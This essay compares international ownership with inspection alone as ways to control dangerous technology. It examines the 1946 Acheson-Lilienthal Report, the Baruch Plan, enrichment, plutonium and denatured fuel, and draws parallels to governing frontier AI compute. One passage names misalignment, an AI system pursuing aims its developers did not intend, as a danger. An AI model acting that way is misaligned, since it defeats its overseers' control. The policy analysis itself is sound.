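# International ownership or inspection alone as a way to control a dangerous technology, from atomic energy to frontier AI

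## What are the two strategies, and where did the choice between them arise?

States that want the benefits of a dangerous technology but do not trust one another with it have two main ways to control it together. Under international ownership, an international body owns the dangerous materials or facilities and, in most proposals, runs them with its own staff. Under inspection alone, states or companies carry out the dangerous activities themselves, and outside inspectors check that they follow agreed rules. The choice first arose over atomic energy, in the months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), who were consultants to the US State Department, advised it that inspection alone could not work and that an international body should own and run the dangerous parts of the field. The same choice has now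 arisen for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. In both cases, most of the argument depends on a few facts about how the technology works.

### From uranium ore to a bomb

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of very heavy atomic nuclei. A neutron strikes a nucleus and splits it; the split releases energy and more neutrons, and these go on to split other nuclei. In a bomb this chain reaction runs through the material almost at once. In a reactor the operators hold it at a steady rate and draw off the heat. Uranium is the only natural substance that can keep a chain reaction going, as the consultants explained in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, so every programme, civil or military, starts with uranium ore. (Thorium, another heavy metal, can yield explosive material too, but only in combination with a fair amount of uranium.)

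Uranium ore needs extensive processing before it can be used in a bomb. More than 99 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. About 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, the form that can. A separation plant can enrich the uranium by raising the share of uranium-235, to a few per cent for most power reactors and to around 90 per cent for a typical bomb. Alternatively, the uranium can go into a reactor, where neutrons turn part of the uranium-238 into plutonium. Chemists then dissolve the used fuel and extract the plutonium, which can also be used in a bomb.

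A country that wants only electricity will build much of what a bomb-maker needs. Its reactors produce plutonium as well as heat, and an enrichment plant that supplies power stations can also produce material for weapons. The UN Atomic Energy Commission (1946), which governments had set up that January to propose a system of control, found that most of the steps required for peaceful use are also steps toward a weapon. It considered three ways a state might cheat: diversion, which means secretly moving material or capacity from a declared, permitted use to a forbidden one; building a clandestine facility, whose existence is hidden from inspectors; and openly seizing the plants and stocks on its own soil.

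### The consultants and their plan

James F. Byrnes, the American Secretary of State, wanted a policy ready for the talks at the new UN commission. On 7 January 1946 he appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, his under secretary, whose members included General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb project. The committee passed the detailed work to five consultants, whom Acheson (1946) listed in the letter to Byrnes accompanying the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. David Lilienthal, the chairman, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and sold power. Chester Barnard was president of a telephone company, Charles Thomas was a vice-president of the chemical firm Monsanto, and Harry Winne was a vice-president of General Electric. The others largely followed the lead of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory. Four of the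 five consultants helped to run large enterprises, which may have influenced their decision to propose an enterprise.

They finished in under eight weeks. They wrote in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that they first looked for a way to make inspection provide security. They gave up because they thought rivalry between nations, each free to run dangerous plants, would overwhelm any inspectorate. Byrnes published the report as a basis for public discussion and said it was not a statement of policy.

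The proposal had failed by early 1947, according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, had taken most of it to the UN on 14 June 1946, adding punishments that no veto in the Security Council could block. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied that a ban on the weapons must come before any controls. Governments did create an international agency in 1957, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but they gave it the job of overseeing national programmes, not taking them over. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, calls it a weaker version of the body planned in 1946, and adds that by the 1950s prospectors had found so much uranium that controlling the mines was no longer practical.

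### The range between bookkeeping and ownership

Ownership and inspection each cover part of a longer scale of control. The table below lists the five forms of control that the UN commission defined, with ownership added as the last row.

| Form of control | What the international body may do | Who runs the plant day to day |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting | Prescribe how operators measure and report key materials, and audit the figures | The national or private operator |
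| Inspection | Scrutinise operations on the spot, watch the gates, survey from the air and ground for hidden sites | The national or private operator |
| Supervision | Work beside the managers every day, require a certain design or process, halt the plant for stocktaking | The national or private operator, under orders on some points |
| Licensing | Permit an activity on conditions, which may include accounting, inspection or supervision | The licence holder |
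| Management | Appoint the managers and take the daily decisions | The international body |
| Ownership with operation | Hold title as well as take the daily decisions | The international body |

The rows overlap, as they do for uranium refineries. The UN Atomic Energy Commission found that good managers could account for the uranium passing through some refineries to within about one per cent over a year. Over a single month, the error might be several times as great unless someone stopped the plant and cleaned out the material still in process. Inspectors who want a reliable figure therefore need the power to order a shutdown, which makes them partly supervisors. The commission still judged this kind of inspection adequate against diversion from declared mines and refineries. It was far more worried about enrichment plants, because their product could be used directly in a weapon.

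The owner of a facility or material can also be different from its operator. The commission noted that a manager need not be an owner, and the American text that became *The Baruch Plan* called for "managerial control or ownership" of the dangerous activities, as if either would do. The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international body that would own the enrichment plants and the large plutonium-producing reactors and run them with its own staff. The Authority would also do all the mining, but it might lease deposits it could not own. It would keep title to reactor fuel and lease it to reactors that nations or companies ran themselves, and under *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* the lease would give its staff a right of entry. A description of any of these arrangements as "international ownership" is therefore incomplete unless it also says who runs the plant.

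The Authority was not to take over everything. The consultants thought that a complete monopoly would be hard to live under and would lose public support, so they reserved to it only what can be called the dangerous stages: steps that are, or could easily become, part of making the thing that the agreement forbids. Their test in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* was whether an installation, as built or after subtle alterations, solved one of the three problems of making a bomb, namely

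- getting the raw material,
- producing plutonium or uranium-235 in sufficient quantity and quality, and
- turning these into a weapon.

The consultants judged mining, enrichment, plutonium production and research on atomic explosives to be dangerous. They considered radioactive tracers for medicine and small research reactors safe. Power reactors were a closer case, and counted as safe only if they burned "denatured" fuel, which contained an additive that made it useless for explosives unless someone removed it. The consultants estimated that a state that seized the fuel of one such reactor might need two or three years to make a few bombs from it. Because the safe reactors depended on dangerous ones to make their fuel, about half of all atomic power would remain under the Authority's control. The consultants expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to change as the science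 advanced.

### Six criteria for a workable plan

Before they described their scheme, the consultants set out what any adequate plan would have to do:

1. Reduce the problem of enforcement to manageable proportions.
2. Give clear and reliable danger signals, early enough for other nations to act on them.
3. Provide security if it works and, if it fails or international relations collapse, still leave a nation such as the United States relatively secure compared with any other.
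4. Avoid being wholly negative and police-like, and so encourage the beneficial uses of atomic energy and the growth of knowledge.
5. Cope with new dangers as the field develops, which calls for an organisation that can extend or contract its reach.
6. Involve international action, and minimise rivalry between nations in the dangerous parts of the work.

The list is useful but not neutral. The consultants presented it just after announcing that they had given up on inspection, and their demand that a plan be more than police-like nearly rules out inspection alone by definition. The clause about the United States reflects its position at the time, when it was the only country with the bomb and was being asked to give it up. Early warning, safety in the event of collapse and room to adapt are fairer tests that can be applied to either strategy and to technologies the consultants never imagined.

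### What there is to own or inspect in AI

A modern AI model consists of model weights, a very large set of numbers that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Developers set these numbers in a training run, in which specialised chips adjust the weights repeatedly, using enormous quantities of text and other data. Running the finished model for users is called inference. Training and inference both take compute, or computing power, which people in the field measure in operations (FLOP) or in chips. A large training run needs a cluster, which is thousands of chips wired together to work on one task.

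The leading AI companies use chips in industrial quantities. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts different makes of chip into equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. On that scale, it estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million chips at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The margins are wide, and DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. OpenAI's chips alone accounted for 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity, which is enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes and more than nine times the company's capacity two years earlier.

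Most of the companies that build the leading models do not own the machines they use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Ownership and operation are therefore already often separate in AI, for ordinary commercial reasons. An international body could in principle own the data centres in which companies go on training models, or train models itself on chips that somebody else owns.

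Harmless and dangerous work overlap in AI at least as much as they did with uranium. A cluster that trains a dangerous model can train a harmless one the next month, or run a model that answers customers' questions. In 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute for inference and half for research and training. Model weights have no good nuclear counterpart, because a thief can copy them without removing the original, whereas stolen plutonium leaves a gap in the stock that an accountant may find.

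Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, list further differences that make 1946 an imperfect guide to controlling AI. States funded and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas private companies lead in AI. Atomic energy had no proven economic value in 1946, so governments could discuss restricting it without closing down existing industries, while businesses around the world already depend on AI. The nuclear supply chain also seemed easier to control without disrupting industry. Zaidi and Dafoe still regard the episode as a rare case in which great powers seriously discussed how to avoid an arms race in a new technology, and influential people in the state that held the monopoly considered giving it up.

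People who want international control of AI are concerned about three dangers. The first is a race, in which states or companies that fear falling behind advance faster than they can do so safely. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that additional nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can strike back after any attack. They see no similar limit for AI, which suggests that an AI race might have no natural stopping point. The second danger is misuse, in which a government, a criminal group or a single person uses a capable system to do harm, such as by attacking computer networks. The third is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. The nuclear comparison is weakest for misalignment, because reactors can have accidents but don't pursue aims. The consultants of 1946 were concerned with what nations might do with uranium, so the Atomic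 Development Authority would not have faced the problem that a misaligned system would pose for an international owner.

Some people conclude that governments should ban the most dangerous AI work outright, even if an international body would be the one doing it. That leaves three questions. At which stages, and against which of these dangers, does international ownership give security that inspection alone cannot? Must the international body also run what it owns? When would a ban work better than either ownership or inspection?

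## Why did the 1946 report conclude that inspection alone would fail?

In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants concluded unanimously that inspection could not provide security if it was "superimposed on an otherwise uncontrolled exploitation of atomic energy by national governments". Under such a system, nations would promise not to make atomic bombs and would admit international inspectors, but would carry on mining, enriching and running reactors as they pleased. The consultants objected to this arrangement rather than to inspectors as such. Some of their reasons were technical, but they gave more weight to how inspectors, citizens and rival governments were likely to behave.

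The 1946 report's conclusion therefore applies only to inspection of unrestricted national programmes. If inspectors cannot cope with such programmes, they need some further safeguard, but international ownership is only one option. A treaty could leave the plants in national hands but limit their number or type. It could also let outside staff halt a plant or require changes to its design, as the UN commission's category of supervision allowed.

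### What the inspectors would have to watch

The technical argument began with the overlap between peaceful and military work. An inspector who finds a plant running normally has learned little about what will happen to its product. In *The Baruch Plan*, written for the US Congress in 1972, Leneice Wu identified the need to work out the intent behind an operation as an inherent difficulty of inspection. The consultants thought that no system of inspection could give reasonable security against diversion if a treaty allowed a nation to use a reactor's heat but forbade it to put the plutonium in bombs.

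To learn what thorough inspection would require, the consultants turned to a technical committee that the wartime bomb project had set up under Manson Benedict, with the physicists Luis Alvarez, Robert Bacher and Philip Morrison among its members. They came away convinced that

- every stage from ore to weapon needs some control, on every route that leads from one to the other;
- outside control at any single point is too unreliable to be the only safeguard;
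- the work calls for a large, varied and highly qualified staff; and
- the controllers must do research of their own and know each operation as thoroughly as the people who run it.

Controlling uranium alone would not have been enough. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, the official printing of the same document, warned that a country that slipped enough uranium past the controls could use it to make explosive material out of thorium. They wanted controls on thorium as well, to make up for errors in the control of uranium.

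The need to watch every stage is a reason for more inspection, whoever runs the plants. Uranium could go missing from an international mine as well as from a national one, and the international managers would still have to account for it. International ownership adds the freedom to arrange the work so that it is easy to check. The consultants expected the Atomic Development Authority to leave some deposits alone because they were hard to audit, and to prefer one method of enrichment to another because it was easier to control. It could also avoid sites where local politics might interfere. Inspectors would have to accept national plants as they were built, unless a treaty gave them a say in the design. But states could get part of the advantage of ownership by giving inspectors stronger powers.

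Readers in 1946 could not check all of the technical case. The consultants admitted leaving out some facts for security reasons. Wu gives the example of thorium, which the consultants recommended keeping out of reactors in national hands. They could not explain why, because it was still secret that neutrons turn thorium into a fissionable form of uranium.

### The people who would do the inspecting

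The consultants considered the human problems even more serious than the technical ones, beginning with recruitment. Inspectors would spend their days policing, auditing and looking for bad faith. People who knew enough to do this well would have more interesting things to do, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* called the inspectors' motive "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". Barnard and colleagues thought the job might attract the kind of man who had joined the prohibition squads, which enforced the American ban on alcohol. They contrasted this with the airlines, which had drawn able young people into a growing industry.

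The inspectorate would also have to be large. The consultants cited an estimate that it would take 300 inspectors to offer any real hope of preventing diversion from one nationally run diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by pumping it as a gas through porous barriers. They did not show how the figure was calculated. It was high partly because inspectors would have to do more than check accounts and instruments. They would have to question people of any rank and keep track of where scientists and technologists, probably including students, were working. They would inevitably see some industrial secrets. The consultants expected Americans to find all this as obnoxious as anyone else would, and thought the hostility would wear down the inspectors' morale and loyalty.

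The consultants also worried that friction over inspections would harm relations between governments. Diplomats and general staffs might tolerate having their good faith questioned, but it would be harder to accept foreigners with special privileges and immunities questioning it every day among ordinary citizens. Officials might obstruct, threaten or bribe the inspectors, and even a false accusation of bribery could start a quarrel. The consultants believed such incidents were unavoidable.

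Most of these objections apply to international operation too. An international body that ran a diffusion plant would have to bring in or hire a whole workforce, and the consultants wanted to recruit the Authority's staff from many countries. Some employees would come from the host country, whose government could bribe or threaten them as easily as it could an inspector. The Authority would also have needed to send geologists to look for ore, with a permanent right to resurvey any region. Wu quotes the historian Adam Ulam, who wrote that the Soviet Union was virtually closed to foreigners other than diplomats and Communists between 1946 and 1954 because its rulers did not want outsiders to see how weak it was. A government with that fear would have been hardly more willing to admit foreign geologists than foreign inspectors.

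The consultants argued that people would accept an engineer who brought work and advice more readily than a policeman. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that the Authority's engineers frequently visit nationally run power reactors, mainly to help the operators, and predicted that these visits would reveal more than any direct inspection. This is plausible, because an operator who wants help has a reason to describe the plant accurately. But the argument is about how to organise inspection, since an agency that owned nothing could offer the same technical help in return for access.

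The prediction about recruitment was too pessimistic, at least for a more limited job than the consultants had in mind. The consultants had wanted inspectors who also did research, but Wu observed in 1972 that the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency did not combine the two. They were specialists in checking nuclear materials, and concentrated more on the processing and use of fuel than on mines and refineries. The agency had recruited them without owning the industry they inspected.

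### Why the controller had to be a developer

The consultants also argued that an agency which only policed atomic energy would fall behind the technology. An inspector cannot look for a factory that works on a principle he has never heard of, and an operator who makes a useful discovery may hide it to keep inspectors from knowing what to look for. The consultants therefore wanted the controllers to be at least as inventive and well informed as anyone who might try to evade them.

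One example was the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which were so large and used so much power that a secret copy would be hard to hide. The consultants thought enrichment would probably always need such plants, but *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* pointed out that this was "not a law of nature". If someone invented a smaller and more economical method, inspectors looking for another Oak Ridge would miss it. The people responsible for preventing atomic war therefore had to be the first to learn of such advances, and the consultants did not believe those people could do so without designing reactors and exploring for ore themselves.

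The consultants applied this reasoning even to the bomb. Scientists still knew little about what atomic explosives might do, and they considered that ignorance a danger in itself. A ban on further research would be hard to enforce and would prolong the ignorance, while leaving the research to nations would intensify their rivalry. The consultants concluded that the Authority should do the research itself.

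Barnard and colleagues made the same argument against a proposal, from some responsible people, to bury atomic energy and make further inquiry illegal. The consultants thought that nobody could eliminate curiosity by policing it, and that attempts to do so led to inquisitions and secret police. They preferred to make use of curiosity by giving scientists an attractive place to work that was also responsible for security. This argument is stronger against a ban on all inquiry than against a ban on a few large and expensive activities, since people can go on thinking about enrichment without being allowed to build a plant.

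The need for technical judgement became clear almost at once. The State Department published the consultants' work on 28 March 1946, and members of the public soon asked how much safety the "denaturing" of reactor fuel provided. By 9 April, according to a press release printed with *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, General Groves had called together leading scientists from the bomb project to examine the question. Baruch told the UN in June that the public seemed to have overestimated denaturing as a safeguard. Wu found that denaturing had still not been demonstrated in practice 25 years later.

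The episode supports the consultants' claim that the line between safe and dangerous work would move, and that an agency unable to redraw it would not deserve confidence. It also shows that experts can be wrong, since Oppenheimer and his colleagues were about as well informed as anyone alive. The scientists whom Groves assembled did not own anything; some were full-time employees of the project and others were consultants. A control agency could likewise employ or consult such people, or run a laboratory and a few reactors of its own, while states kept the production plants.

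A monopoly of the dangerous stages would have given the Authority a better view of the technology than this, because its staff would have run every large plant. But it would not have kept all advances in the Authority's hands. The consultants intended to leave nations free to do any research except on explosives, and wanted the Authority to encourage it vigorously. To hear about other people's discoveries, the Authority would have depended on friendly contact between its own scientists and everyone else's. An inspectorate with good scientists could cultivate the same contacts. (It might find this easier in AI, where, as Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021, the technology is more public and international than atomic energy was.)

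Combining control with development also has a drawback. The engineers who hoped a new type of reactor would succeed would belong to the organisation that decided whether it was safe. The consultants attached great weight to keeping the two jobs together so that people would think about control while planning a plant, but those people could then be reluctant to find fault with it.

### Rivalry and suspicion

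The consultants called national rivalry the heart of the difficulty. It could wreck a treaty even between governments that meant to keep it.

The consultants wrote that suspicion, and the fear it causes, are themselves strong incentives to begin illicit work. Suppose, for example, that two rival countries sign a treaty against atomic weapons, and neither wants an arms race or intends to cheat. Each still runs its own enrichment plants and reactors. The first country knows that inspectors can miss things and that an attack with secretly built bombs would come without warning, so it starts a small secret programme as insurance. The second country does the same for the same reason, and each country's suspicion of the other is now correct.

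Rivalry between countries would do damage even if none of them cheated. Rich uranium ore was known in fewer places than oil, and the consultants expected the competition for it to be fiercer. They also expected governments to expand their atomic industries and build up reserves with war in mind, which a treaty that banned only bombs would permit. Each country would then see its rivals legally getting closer to a weapon.

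Of these two mechanisms, the legal build-up gives stronger support for international ownership. The fear of secret programmes depends on how good the inspectors are. If they are very likely to find a secret programme early, a country has less need to protect itself against one and more to lose by starting one. This part of the political argument therefore depends on the technical and human premises, and better inspection would weaken it. A legal build-up would cause fear even if inspection were perfect. Inspectors could report that a country had kept every rule, and its neighbours would still know that it had enrichment plants, trained crews and a stock of material that it could turn to weapons. To remove that fear, governments would have to keep the dangerous stages out of national hands, either by giving them to an international owner or by forbidding them to everyone. This is the consultants'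 best reason for going beyond inspection, and it applies most strongly between countries that already regard one another as possible enemies.

In *The Principles of Nuclear Control*, Ozga (2001) compared the ideas of the 1940s with the inspection system that states later adopted, and largely sided with the consultants. Ozga found that departing from their principles had weakened the system, much as analysts at the time had predicted. It could not reassure everyone, and some governments took their own measures to protect themselves. But it also won broad international acceptance, which the 1946 plan never did, and the officials who settled for it thought imperfect control was better than none. After the Gulf War of 1991, governments set about strengthening the system with measures that included more reporting by states and more access for inspectors. This recovered some of what the consultants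 had wanted without transferring ownership.

The consultants claimed only that there would be "no lawful rivalry" for raw materials once the Authority took over. Nations could still have competed unlawfully or for influence over the Authority. It would have had to decide which mines to work when the world did not need them all, and how much to pay for the ore it took over. It would also have decided which countries got the big reactors and their power, and how large a stockpile each region should hold. The consultants listed most of these questions themselves and said that they were not easy, but that practical answers could be found.

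Governments were less confident. Wu records Gromyko's objection that international ownership would lead the agency to act arbitrarily in matters that belonged to each state. The UN Atomic Energy Commission also saw a need to guard against abuse of power. In its second report, in 1947, it proposed that the agency hold its property only as a trustee for the states that signed the treaty. It wanted the treaty to specify how plants and stockpiles would be distributed among countries, because it thought these decisions affected world security too much to leave to the agency.

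Some of the rivalry would therefore have moved from the mines and plants to the negotiation of the treaty and then to the agency's governing board. That would still have been an improvement, because governments argue more or less openly over where to put a reactor, and none gains a bomb by winning. But it would have depended on every major rival joining. A country that expected its opponents to dominate the board would have had good reason to stay out and build its own plants, and the members would have feared it as much as before.

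### The doubts of Conant and Groves, and the inspection that remained

When the consultants first presented their plan, two members of Acheson's committee were concerned that it minimised the need for inspection and described inspection too negatively. They were General Groves and James Conant, a chemist who was president of Harvard. Conant considered it vital that inspectors be free to go where they needed to. According to Wu, Lilienthal readily agreed to make changes, but the general tone remained negative.

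Conant and Groves also doubted that inspection alone would work. Both signed the committee's letter of 17 March, which was printed with the consultants' text. In it, the committee praised an agency that would combine the power to develop atomic energy with powers of inspection and supervision, and wrote that a body with "merely police-like powers" offered little hope. Conant and Groves disagreed with the consultants about how much inspection an international owner would still need.

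John Hancock, a member of Baruch's delegation, went further and preferred more inspection to more ownership. He argued that governments would refuse to give up uranium that was a by-product of mines important to their economies. Acheson replied that the Russians would not accept inspection as the main safeguard, and the two men never settled the point. Gromyko proved Acheson right in July 1946, when he told a committee of the UN commission that the proposed inspection was incompatible with national sovereignty and that its importance had been exaggerated. But he later called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", so the Soviet position did little to support either side of the American argument.

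The plan itself included a good deal of inspection, not all of it labelled as such. The consultants called inspection a vital component of any system of control, and said they aimed to limit and simplify it enough to make it practical. The Authority would look for illicit mines while surveying the world for uranium. It would approve the designs of nationally run reactors, and its researchers would also act as inspectors when they visited the laboratories that used them. The consultants hoped to need large-scale inspection only for raw materials. They expected the ban on national work in the dangerous stages to make violations much easier to recognise, and thought that a complete secret programme, from the mine to the bomb, would be too big to hide. Wu points out that they seem to have given little thought to a black market in nuclear material, which would let a buyer skip most of those steps.

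The hardest case was a suspicious building that the Authority had no right to enter. The Authority would own nothing there and would have leased nothing to the occupants, so it could not use its powers as an owner. The consultants suggested that it might take its evidence to an international court. If the judges found the evidence adequate, they could ask the country to let the Authority's staff in. The consultants admitted that this idea raised "a host of questions" and did not explain what would happen if the country refused.

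The UN commission took the problem more seriously. Its first report called for the agency's representatives to have access throughout every member's territory, without interference from national or local authorities. Its second report, which also provided for international ownership, contained 21 proposals about inspections, surveys and exploration, six of them on investigating clandestine activities. Even with the known plants under international ownership, inspectors would still need wide powers to search for unknown ones, and Conant had been right to insist on their freedom of access.

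## How does banning the activity itself make violations easier to detect?

Banning an activity outright makes violations easier to detect because inspectors who find a hidden plant do not also have to find out what it is for. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of 1946 proposed that only an international Atomic Development Authority could lawfully mine uranium, enrich it or run large plutonium-producing reactors. A country that did any of these things itself would break the treaty. This is bright-line illegality, meaning that the activity itself is the violation and nobody has to prove its purpose. The report counts this among the great advantages of its plan, under which "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal".

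### The mine and the reactor

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* gives uranium mining as one example. If every country may mine uranium for peaceful use, a mine that supplies a power station looks the same as one that supplies a bomb factory, so inspectors have to follow the ore wherever it goes. If only the international agency may mine uranium, a mine opened by anyone else is a "red light", and other governments need not wait for evidence that someone is misusing the ore. Wu observed in *The Baruch Plan* that this warning also comes early, when the country is still far enough from a finished weapon for others to act.

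The other illustration was a reactor that makes plutonium, which can go into a bomb or into the fuel of other reactors. A government that lawfully runs such a reactor can always explain its stock of plutonium as fuel. If only the agency may design and operate these reactors, a government caught running one can't use that explanation as a defence. Building one would also be prohibited, so other countries could object before the reactor had produced any plutonium.

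The rule doesn't make violations easier to detect in activities that countries may still run themselves. The consultants meant to let countries run power reactors on leased fuel, and someone would still have to check that the operators ran them properly. An operator might, for example, replace part of the reactor's structure with uranium or thorium to breed new explosive material, so the consultants suggested making the structural iron or lead impossible to remove. The rule also wouldn't expose a thief on the Authority's own staff, because the Authority's plants would be legal and only careful accounting would show a loss.

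Some later treaties ban an activity outright, while others ban it only for certain purposes. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, contrasts a ban on nuclear tests, where a country has either tested or not, with biological weapons control, which permits defensive work but forbids offensive work. Roberts describes the line between the two as murky. A laboratory that grows a dangerous microbe could be doing either.

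### What the rule does to the evidence

Bayes' rule, a formula for how far a piece of evidence should change a belief, shows why this matters. All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that 2 per cent of states are cheating, in the sense that they are secretly working on a bomb. Where national plants are legal, inspectors look for suspicious signs, such as a gap in the accounts or a plant that is bigger than the country seems to need. Suppose that such a sign appears in 90 per cent of cheating states and also in 30 per cent of honest ones, since honest operators lose track of material and overbuild too. The chance that a state showing the sign is a cheat is then

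(0.02 × 0.90) ÷ (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.30) = 0.018 ÷ 0.312, or about 6 per cent.

Suppose that an international body has a monopoly, and that the alarm is raised when inspectors report an unauthorised plant. They find one in only 60 per cent of cheating states, because cheats hide them, and wrongly report one in 0.5 per cent of honest states. The same calculation gives 0.012 ÷ 0.0169, so about 71 per cent of alarms are correct. The table applies these rates to 1,000 imaginary states, 20 of them cheating, and adds a case in which inspectors make more mistakes.

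| Rule | Cheating states that raise the alarm (of 20) | Honest states that raise the alarm (of 980) | Chance that a state raising the alarm is cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| National plants are legal | 18 | 294 | about 6 per cent |
| Monopoly, with false alarms in 0.5 per cent of honest states | 12 | about 5 | about 71 per cent |
| Monopoly, with false alarms in 5 per cent of honest states | 12 | 49 | about 20 per cent |

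In this example, the monopoly's inspectors catch fewer cheats, but their alarms are much stronger evidence of cheating because honest states so rarely set them off. If the false alarm rate rises from 0.5 to 5 per cent, however, an alarm is again more likely to be wrong than right.

False alarms could come from a misread photograph, a lying informant or a factory that merely resembles a forbidden one. According to Roberts, the Clinton administration apparently failed to persuade critics that a pharmaceutical plant it had bombed in Sudan was doing weapons work. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, a second positive finding of the same quality would raise the estimated chance of cheating from about 20 to about 75 per cent, provided it was independent of the first. Two reports that rest on the same informant would not have this effect, but a visit to the site might. The right to enter a suspicious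 building, which the consultants left vague, therefore matters even under a bright-line rule.

The example also shows a drawback. If no alarm sounds, the chance that a given state is cheating falls to about 0.3 per cent where national plants are legal, but only to about 0.8 per cent under the monopoly, whose inspectors miss eight cheats out of 20. A clear rule makes any discovery stronger evidence of cheating, but inspectors still have to find the violation.

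### Uranium in unexpected places

A bright line is therefore of little use unless the forbidden activity leaves traces that outsiders can see. The consultants expected a secret programme's size to reveal it, and for mining they also relied on geology. They knew that uranium was fairly common and expected prospectors to find more. But they wrote in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that, as they understood from the authorities, rich deposits formed only under very special conditions, which would limit the areas to survey and control.

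It was reasonable at the time to think that the world's uranium supply was manageable, because few places were known to yield uranium good enough for weapons. Summerscales mentions two of them, Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia and Shinkolobwe in the Belgian Congo. Shinkolobwe's ore was typically 65 per cent uranium, and the mine was so important during the war that officials removed it from maps. Fred Searls, a mining engineer on Baruch's delegation, disagreed that the supply was manageable and told Baruch that the proposed arrangement would be difficult.

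Searls's view proved more accurate. In the following years prospectors found uranium in places where nobody had expected it in 1946, and Wu thought in retrospect that this mattered more than the disagreement among the experts. A country could mine its own ordinary deposits without going near the famous mines. In the invented example, suppose that inspectors now find only 10 per cent of secret mines instead of 60 per cent, and that false alarms stay at 0.5 per cent. About 29 per cent of alarms would then be correct, and nine cheats in ten would escape notice. Secret mining would still be illegal, but the ban would do much less to help inspectors detect it.

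Mining also had a weakness as a bright line because honest people had reasons to do it. As Hancock had pointed out, a country mining other metals could produce uranium as a by-product. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the general dilemma that states want to limit competition over a military technology without losing valuable civilian uses. They argue that the difficulty comes less from the technology having two uses than from how this affects the information available for arms control. A bright line deals with the information problem by banning the civilian use too, and the more states value that use, the harder they will resist.

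Baruch's delegation gave up this point before the negotiations began. It preferred to license private mines, and spoke of the Authority's "dominion" over raw materials, a word vague enough to cover many arrangements. The American proposals called for the Authority to own all uranium once it was produced, but left mining under national control, subject to a system of controls. The UN Atomic Energy Commission agreed in its first report that the agency need not own mines or ore still in the ground. Under such a system, a new mine is no longer a warning sign by itself. An inspector has to ask whether it has a licence and where the ore goes, the kind of question the consultants had hoped to avoid.

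The consultants' other example, the plutonium reactor, held up better. Nobody makes plutonium by accident while looking for vanadium, and in 1946 no country had an industry that depended on it. (For AI, a limit on the compute used in a training run would be a bright line of the same kind, and would similarly depend on how many ordinary businesses had reason to cross it.)

### Fuel that was supposed to be useless for bombs

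A bright line between safe and dangerous activities also has to stay fixed. The consultants warned that theirs would change, and the rule about denatured fuel changed first. They had classed national power reactors as safe because they assumed an additive could make the fuel useless for explosives. The monopoly of the dangerous stages did not depend on denaturing, so Time magazine exaggerated when it called their brief statement about it the "heart & soul" of the plan. But without denaturing, the Authority would have had to run every power reactor itself, which was close to the complete monopoly the consultants wanted to avoid.

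They did not say publicly what the additive was. It was another isotope of the same element, with atoms that behave the same way chemically but differ in weight. For uranium-235, the obvious choice is uranium-238, and the mixture is much like the low-enriched fuel of most power reactors today. For plutonium, according to Nuclear Policy 101's lecture notes *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan* (2021), the additives were plutonium-240 and plutonium-242, which build up anyway in a reactor run to produce electricity economically. A country cannot separate the isotopes by ordinary chemical means, so it needs a plant of the same general type as the wartime ones at Oak Ridge, though smaller.

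In April 1946, General Groves assembled twelve scientists, including Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas, two of the five consultants. In a statement printed with *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, they estimated that a country would need one to three years to build a separation plant and process enough material for a significant number of bombs. A country that already had such a plant might need only months. The scientists advised against counting on even a year's delay without reasonable assurance that no such plants existed. Denatured uranium was therefore safe only while the ban on national enrichment held, and that ban relied on inspectors finding any secret plant.

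The scientists also admitted that in some cases denaturing would not entirely prevent the making of weapons, but would make them much less effective. This was true of plutonium. Plutonium-240 gives off neutrons on its own, and these can start the chain reaction before the bomb has compressed its core enough, which greatly weakens the explosion. This was a serious problem for a primitive design like the Nagasaki bomb. According to Nuclear Policy 101, better designs that might overcome it, including hollow cores, had been suggested before the first test explosion in 1945. American tests later in the decade showed that these improvements worked.

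In 1962 the United States exploded a nuclear device that used reactor-grade plutonium instead of weapon-grade plutonium. The Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium* gives the yield as less than 20 kilotons and reports that the government declassified the result in July 1977. *What Was the Pu-240 Content of the Plutonium ...?* (Jones, 2013) notes that officials released few other facts and that the details of the test have been controversial. How far the result applies to the fuel of a modern power station depends on how much plutonium-240 the device contained. The United States also had long experience of weapons design when it carried out the test. Even so, a government could not safely assume that such plutonium was useless for bombs and let others hold large stocks of it.

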